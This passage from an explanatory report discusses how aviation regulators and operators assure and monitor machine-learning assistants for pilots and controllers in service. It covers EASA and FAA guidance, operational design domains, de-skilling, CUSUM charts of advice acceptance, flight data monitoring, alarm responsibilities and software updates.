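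Stroeve and colleagues propose simulating ISA together with controllers and pilots whose reactions vary, to estimate how often runway incursions would occur, but they have not yet done so. Such a simulation needs realistic data on human behaviour, so trials with real operators are still necessary, even though they cannot establish the final accident rate. Regulators can also limit an assistant's first use and require monitoring in service.

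### Counting failures or studying successful work

Hollnagel calls the traditional view of safety "Safety-I". In this view, an operation is safe if few things go wrong, so investigators look for the causes of failures and try to remove them. "Safety-II" defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, and its supporters study how people achieve this in everyday work.

Accidents are so rare that a developer may have none to analyse but thousands of ordinary landing approaches. This is a good argument for Safety-II, which studies how work goes right as well as how it goes wrong. Neogi and colleagues say that data on how people succeed are limited, so designers may automate a task without realising that the task helped the operator recover from surprises. Project Bluebird's agents failed on safety without a single loss of separation, which is another reason not to rely on counting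 failures.

Critics say that Safety-II misrepresents the traditional approach. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2020 that safety engineers have long worked to prevent hazards through design, rather than only counting failures after they happen. Her own approach attributes accidents to inadequate control, which can arise even when every part works as intended.

Successful outcomes can hide dangerous habits. Suppose a stable approach leads to a hard landing or similar event once in 10,000 times. If continuing an unstable approach makes this 100 times more likely, 99 out of 100 such landings will still go well. A crew could easily conclude from experience that continuing is safe. In AIN's report, the Civil Aviation Authority calls the practice "insidious" because uneventful landings can make the safety margin seem acceptable.

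Before an assistant is approved, studying normal work will usually provide more information than waiting for failures. Researchers could record how early pilots slow the aircraft, how often the monitoring pilot speaks up and how often crews go around, with and without the assistant. A decline in any of these could reveal a weaker safety barrier long before an accident. Researchers need to judge each approach against limits set in advance, and count an unstable approach as a failure of the go-around barrier even if it ends in a smooth landing.

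## Monitoring the operator and the assistant in service

An assistant that meets all its targets when a regulator approves it can do worse a year later, even if nobody has changed the software. Traffic patterns shift, airlines buy new aircraft, and pilots and controllers get used to having help. Testing beforehand also can't rule out rare failures, so EASA expects developers and operators to keep checking an assistant once it is in use.

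### What EASA's guidance requires

The guidance builds on the operational design domain, the conditions for which developers design an assistant and regulators approve it. For a landing assistant, this might cover certain aircraft types, airports, winds and approach speeds. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that developers also use the domain to select and prepare their data. A condition they leave out of the domain will therefore probably be missing from the training data too.

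EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and checking how much data each contains and how stable the model is there. Three conditions with five ranges each make 5³ = 125 cells. Ten such conditions make nearly 10 million, and SafeTeam's landing model uses about 600 inputs. No airline could record enough flights to fill that many cells, so some gaps will be found only in service.

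On human factors, EASA asks for a "clear and workable human role", which includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It also suggests that authorities ask whether this role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of agency slides by Waller, lists the risk of de-skilling among the things developers must assess. The slides also move over-reliance from the ethics part of the guidance to the human factors part, where it fits better because researchers can measure it in a trial.

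The system must also record data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives three purposes for these records: monitoring whether people use the system safely, continuous safety assessment by the developer, and investigating accidents and incidents. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper, the developer's continuous assessment involves setting target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, watching for trends that could reduce safety margins, and correcting any problems. The system should also check whether its inputs are still inside the domain.

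EASA leaves the numbers to the developer. This is reasonable because a runway sequencer and a drone risk map fail in different ways, but it doesn't settle how unreliable an assistant must become before someone switches it off.

A useful record for each piece of advice would include the software version, the inputs, the advice, the model's confidence, the operator's response and how long the response took. Someone also has to add what happened afterwards, because otherwise an organisation can count how often operators agree with the assistant but not how often either is right.

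Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none for the two most critical of aviation's five software levels. These models stay fixed after training, so they cannot learn undesirable behaviour in service, but they can become less accurate as conditions change.

### Legal status in late 2026

The concept paper is guidance, not law. However, EASA can already apply the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for a product when existing rules do not cover a new technology.

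EASA is still preparing binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet answered them. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan for the whole task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licensing to aerodromes, so completing the framework will probably take some time.

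The proposal responds to the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to products that EU aviation safety law already covers. Instead, Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when they write aviation rules. That section deals with risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

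The Act's duty to monitor products after they reach the market is in a different chapter, which Article 108 does not mention. For aviation products, the duty to monitor an assistant in service will therefore have to come mainly from aviation rules.

Regulators differ in how they describe this route. In SafeTeam's regulatory review, the Spanish aviation authority treats the drone risk assistant as a high-risk system under the AI Act itself, with a post-market monitoring plan and a channel for reporting incidents. The authority cites the Act's list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure and transport, but that entry names road traffic, not aviation. The review is also inconsistent, stating in one place that the tool "qualifies" as high-risk and in another that it "likely" does. A planning tool that runs on an office computer is a borderline case. Its developer would need legal advice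 on which route applies, though a monitoring plan would be worth having under either.

In June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to amendments that simplify some of the Act's rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with individual projects and expects general standards to follow. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than detailed certification rules. One principle is to distinguish "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. As in Europe, the first approvals are for fixed models.

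The best-documented case is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a slow calculation with a small neural network. Collins chose it partly because the risk is low, since the pilot makes the decision and the software is at the second-lowest of the five levels. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its domain, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would count and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses to settle new certification questions case by case.

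Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a valuable pathfinder. One of the three works for Collins and the other two for helicopter manufacturers, so they have an interest in showing that certification is possible. The agreement shows that a regulator and a company can settle on a method, but not how pilots use the recommendations in service.

The FAA also worries that a planned joint standard for Europe and America focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants evidence of properties such as the model's expected error, its confidence and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. These figures would make a good baseline for monitoring, because an airline could recalculate the error every month and compare it with the approved value.

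### When the inputs or the model change

The simplest warning sign is an input outside the domain, such as an approach speed higher than any in the training data. Inputs also need to be checked in combination, because a heavy aircraft, a strong tailwind and a high-altitude airport may each be within limits even though the data contain no flight that combined all three. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the domain from recorded data with a method that can also serve as a monitor, warning before the system leaves its limits.

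Such a monitor cannot detect every decline. If an airline tells its pilots to slow down later, the speeds four miles from the runway may still be within the domain but no longer predict the same outcomes as in the training data. The airline has to compare predictions with outcomes to notice this. For example, the landing assistant's fall in recall would show up as about 12 correct alerts in 1,000 approaches instead of the expected 26.

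Missed events are the most direct signal, but they produce no alert, so someone has to search all the flights for problems and then check what the assistant predicted. The airline can count false alarms fairly only on flights where the crew does not see the alerts.

### When the operator's skill or vigilance declines

An operator's skill can fade without affecting results for as long as the assistant works, so the only reliable check is to have operators do the task without it. European airline pilots already take proficiency checks in a simulator, usually every six months, and an airline could add an approach with the assistant switched off. Comparing how far each pilot strays from the correct speed and path from one check to the next could reveal a gradual decline well before anyone fails, whereas a pass or fail result would reveal little.

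The check should cover thinking skills as well as handling skills. A tower controller who has used a sequencing assistant for a year may still give clear instructions but take longer to decide which aircraft should go first.

Vigilance can drop within a single shift. The time a controller takes to answer a routine call or notice a change on the screen gives some indication of this. Response times also rise when traffic is heavy, so a fair comparison needs periods with similar traffic. Body sensors such as CODA's headset could add live estimates, with the uncertainties already described.

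Airport security uses a more direct method to measure detection in everyday work. Software inserts artificial images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, and supervisors can see how many each screener finds. This also keeps screeners alert, since a target may appear at any time. An air traffic organisation could hardly do the same with live traffic, because a controller might turn a real aircraft to avoid an imaginary one. It could instead plant errors in a simulator session, or in a copy of the assistant that a controller checks while off duty.

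### When reliance no longer matches accuracy

The operator may trust the assistant too much (complacency) or too little (distrust), even when both are as good as before. Distrust can follow a few conspicuous errors and last longer than the fault that caused them.

*The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) proposes early indicators, including trends in how often operators override the AI and how often the two reach conflicting decisions. In SafeTeam's regulatory review, the UK CAA similarly suggests including the number of controller interventions and the time taken to resolve conflicts in regular safety reviews. Software can record all of these automatically, but none of them shows whether the operator or the AI was right.

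| What declines | Signals | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or model | Inputs outside the domain; missed events; confidence that does not match results | An alert that prevents a problem looks false |
| Operator's skill or vigilance | Checks without the assistant; response times; missed calls | Busy periods also slow responses |
| Fit between reliance and accuracy | Wrong advice accepted; correct advice rejected; time spent checking | Acceptance and override rates alone |

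The declines can also cause each other. When a model gets worse, it produces more nuisance alerts and operators stop responding to them. Repairing the model later does not restore the lost trust, so an organisation that tracks only the model would wrongly consider the problem solved.

### A CUSUM chart for acceptance

Acceptance rates vary by chance, so an organisation needs a way to tell when a rate has really changed. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score that rises with evidence of a change and falls with evidence against it, but never goes below zero. Without this floor, a year of good results could build up a large negative score that hides a later decline.

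In this invented example, controllers normally accept 80% of an assistant's advice, and their organisation wants to know if acceptance falls to 70%. The change in score for each answer is the logarithm of how much more likely that answer is at 70% than at 80%:

- Rejection: ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = +0.405
- Acceptance: ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.134

A rejection counts for about three times as much as an acceptance because it is rarer and therefore more informative. The first eight pieces of advice might go like this:

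| Advice | Answer | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | −0.134 | 0 |
| 2 | Rejected | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Accepted | −0.134 | 0.271 |
| 4 | Rejected | +0.405 | 0.676 |
| 5 | Rejected | +0.405 | 1.081 |
| 6 | Accepted | −0.134 | 0.947 |
| 7 | Accepted | −0.134 | 0.813 |
| 8 | Rejected | +0.405 | 1.218 |

Four rejections in eight look alarming, but the score is still far from the alarm level, which this organisation has set at 4. If acceptance has really fallen to 70%, the score rises on average by

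0.30 × 0.405 − 0.70 × 0.134 ≈ 0.028

for each piece of advice. Without rounding, the figure is 0.0282, so the score takes about 4 ÷ 0.0282 = 142 pieces of advice to reach 4. At 80% acceptance the average change is −0.026, which keeps pulling the score back towards zero.

The estimate of 142 is slightly too high, because it ignores the help the score gets from the floor at zero. A fuller calculation gives about 115. The same calculation shows how the choice of alarm level trades speed against false alarms:

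| Alarm level | Average advice before alarm, acceptance at 70% | Average advice between false alarms, acceptance at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 80 | About 800 |
| 4 | About 115 | About 2,500 |
| 5 | About 150 | About 7,000 |

Raising the level from 4 to 5 makes real alarms take about a third longer to come, but makes false ones almost three times rarer. An organisation with many charts would probably want the higher level, because with 20 separate charts at level 4 it would get a false alarm on one of them about once every 125 pieces of advice per chart.

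These averages assume that each answer is independent of the others. But a thunderstorm can produce 30 rejections in an afternoon, and one sceptical controller can reject most advice for a whole shift. Both make false alarms more common, so the organisation should test the alarm level on its own past records before relying on it.

How quickly a chart detects a change also depends on how often the assistant gives advice. At about 31 alerts per 1,000 approaches, an airline with 500 landings a day would receive 142 alerts from SafeTeam's landing model in about nine days. A pilot who lands 200 times a year would take about 23 years to receive that many. A chart like this can monitor a fleet or a control centre, but individual pilots still need simulator checks.

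This chart would not detect a rise in acceptance, which may be a sign of complacency. A second chart could test for a rise to 90%, adding 0.118 for each acceptance and subtracting 0.693 for each rejection. The same method works for any yes-or-no result, such as whether the assistant caught an unstable approach.

### Worse advice or better scrutiny?

An alarm indicates that acceptance has probably fallen but not why, and the possible reasons call for opposite responses. The numbers below are also invented. Each row describes 100 pieces of advice.

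| Situation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 |
| Controllers check more carefully | 68 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 70 |
| Controllers lose trust | 58 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 70 |
| Advice gets worse | 34 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 70 |

Acceptance may fall because controllers are checking more carefully, for example after a training course on the assistant's weaknesses. This fall is an improvement, because ten fewer errors get through. A manager who responded by urging controllers to use the assistant more would undo it.

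When controllers lose trust in the assistant, they catch no more errors than before and reject ten pieces of good advice. The assistant has not changed, so the software needs no repair, although a clearer explanation of its reliability may help.

The last row shows the dangerous case, in which the share of correct advice has halved, from 80% to 40%, but acceptance has fallen by only ten points. These controllers have always accepted 60% of wrong advice, so they accept most of the new errors too. The less carefully operators check, the less an organisation can learn about the assistant from their acceptance rate, and the more it needs a separate measure of accuracy.

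To find the cause, the organisation could draw a random sample of both accepted and rejected advice and have experienced controllers judge each case without knowing what the original controller did. Most of the rejected advice would be wrong whether controllers were checking more carefully (18 of 30) or the advice had got worse (24 of 30). The accepted advice separates the two causes clearly, because 2 of 70 would be wrong if controllers were checking more carefully and 36 of 70 if the advice had got worse.

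### Where the data could come from

Airlines already have much of what they need to monitor pilots and their digital assistants in service. European airlines must run a flight data monitoring programme for aeroplanes heavier than 27 tonnes. Analysts download the recordings after each flight and search them for events such as excessive speed or a late flap setting. The programme must not be punitive and must protect the crew's identity. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* includes a March 2024 proposal to strengthen how airlines run these programmes.

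For the landing assistant, flight data monitoring could show which approaches became unstable and at what height. The recordings would not normally include the assistant's alerts, so the developer would have to add them and synchronise the clocks. Analysts could then calculate recall every month, but the recordings would not normally show whether the pilot noticed an alert.

Incident reports can include what recordings leave out. Only the pilot can explain that a vague alert drew attention away from the airspeed, or that the crew nearly went around because of a warning that made no sense. Under EU law, pilots and controllers must report certain occurrences within 72 hours and can report others voluntarily. The number of reports is a poor measure of risk, however, because it also rises when people become more willing to report. Ziakkas and colleagues point out that operators may hesitate to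 report odd behaviour by an AI if they see it as a technical issue rather than a safety issue. A checkbox for "the assistant contributed" on the reporting form would make such reports easier to find.

A safety management system brings these sources together. It is the organised process, required by international standards, through which an airline or air traffic organisation finds and controls its risks. It has four parts, and each has a job in monitoring an assistant:

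- Safety policy states who may restrict the assistant or switch it off.
- Risk management lists the ways in which it could cause harm and the limits it must stay within.
- Safety assurance keeps the charts and checks that the limits still hold.
- Safety promotion trains operators and tells them what their reports have changed.

Ziakkas and colleagues argue that this work belongs in the existing safety management system, which should be extended rather than replaced. Their paper is a conceptual analysis with no data, but the argument is convincing because airlines and control centres already have staff, meetings and legal duties attached to these systems. A separate AI committee would have to build all of that from scratch.

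How well operators cooperate depends on how management uses the records. A controller who expects a reprimand for rejecting advice will accept more of it, so the acceptance rate will measure obedience.

### Who acts on an alarm

In the year before the Air France 447 accident, the airline's crews reported losing airspeed readings in cruise several times. These reports revealed the hazard, and Air France had begun to replace the airspeed probes, but it had not yet replaced those on the accident aircraft.

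An alarm about an assistant could stall in the same way, because several organisations share the responsibility. The UK CAA reviewed Sierra5 in SafeTeam's report and found no formal understanding of how developers, air traffic organisations and controllers would share accountability. It did note that, under EU Regulation 2017/373, the air traffic organisation would have to validate and approve such an assistant through its own safety management system. The division of responsibilities below is one possible arrangement.

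| Who | First response | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or controller | Stop using the advice and follow the backup procedure | At once |
| Supervisor or chief pilot | Switch the assistant off; reduce traffic if necessary | Same shift |
| Safety manager | Review a sample of cases and set restrictions | Within days |
| Developer | Find the cause and warn other users | Within days |
| Aviation authority | Limit or withdraw the approval | If the others do not control the risk |

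The safety manager needs authority to restrict the assistant before the cause is known. Otherwise each party can wait for another to finish investigating. Agreeing on the response in advance would help. For example, cases could be reviewed when the score reaches 3, and the assistant switched off at 5 unless the review has found a harmless explanation.

Switching the assistant off is safe only if operators can manage without it. A control centre that has cut staff because of the assistant may have to reduce traffic when it switches the assistant off, and a manager who knows this will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the alarm. The organisation should therefore consider the effects of a switch-off before deciding to introduce the assistant.

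The developer can pool records from many airlines and find patterns that a single airline might miss. For example, twenty airlines might each see a few odd alerts in the same kind of weather, too few to stand out on any one airline's charts. With the pooled records, the developer could see the pattern in a week. This requires contracts that let the developer collect the data.

### After a software update

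An update that repairs one weakness can introduce another. Under EASA's guidance, an earlier approval does not automatically carry over when the developer changes the computer platform or the development environment. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the developer must do an impact analysis to decide which evidence to recheck.

A better average is not enough to show that an update is safe. Suppose the old version of a landing assistant flags 530 of 1,000 recorded unstable approaches and the new one flags 600. Recall has improved by seven percentage points, but the new version might have gained 130 alerts and lost 60 of the old ones. If those 60 are mostly approaches in strong tailwinds at one airport, an airline that flies there every day is worse off with the update.

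Replaying stored flights through both versions would reveal this before any pilot sees the new one. The airline could then run the new version silently on live flights for a few weeks to check whether the stored flights still represent current traffic.

Operators learn from experience when to doubt the assistant, and an update makes some of that knowledge wrong even though the screen looks the same. A short briefing should cover what the new version does worse as well as what it does better. The operators' acceptance rate will also change for legitimate reasons, so the organisation has to reset the CUSUM score to zero and set a new baseline. Until there are enough answers to set that baseline, statistical monitoring gives little protection, and the organisation should review more cases by hand.

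Every record needs the assistant's version number. Airlines rarely update all their aircraft on the same day, and mixing versions in one chart could hide a decline in the new version.

### Evidence from real operations

Airlines have long used flight data monitoring, factories have used CUSUM charts since the 1950s, and security screeners are tested with artificial weapons during normal shifts. However, there is no published experience of using these methods on an operator and a machine-learning assistant together.

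Ziakkas and colleagues report that Turkish Airlines, the Lufthansa Group and Sky Express have planned or begun to use AI analytics in their safety management systems. One of the three authors works for Sky Express. These programs analyse safety data in an office and do not advise pilots during flight. The paper gives no results from them. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025, but could not yet report any experience from service.

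The systems that EASA showed at its September 2026 conference were at the demonstration stage. Ryan describes one of the ten finalists in a competition there, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. The UK CAA wants a formal review of SafeTeam's assistants closer to live trials. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still finds uncertainty about how to confidently certify safety-critical aircraft systems that use machine learning.

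This makes the first assistants to enter service an unusually valuable source of evidence, provided that airlines and control centres start measuring early enough. They could record response times, missed events and simulator-check performance for six months before switching an assistant on. They cannot collect this baseline afterwards, because their pilots and controllers will have changed how they work by then.
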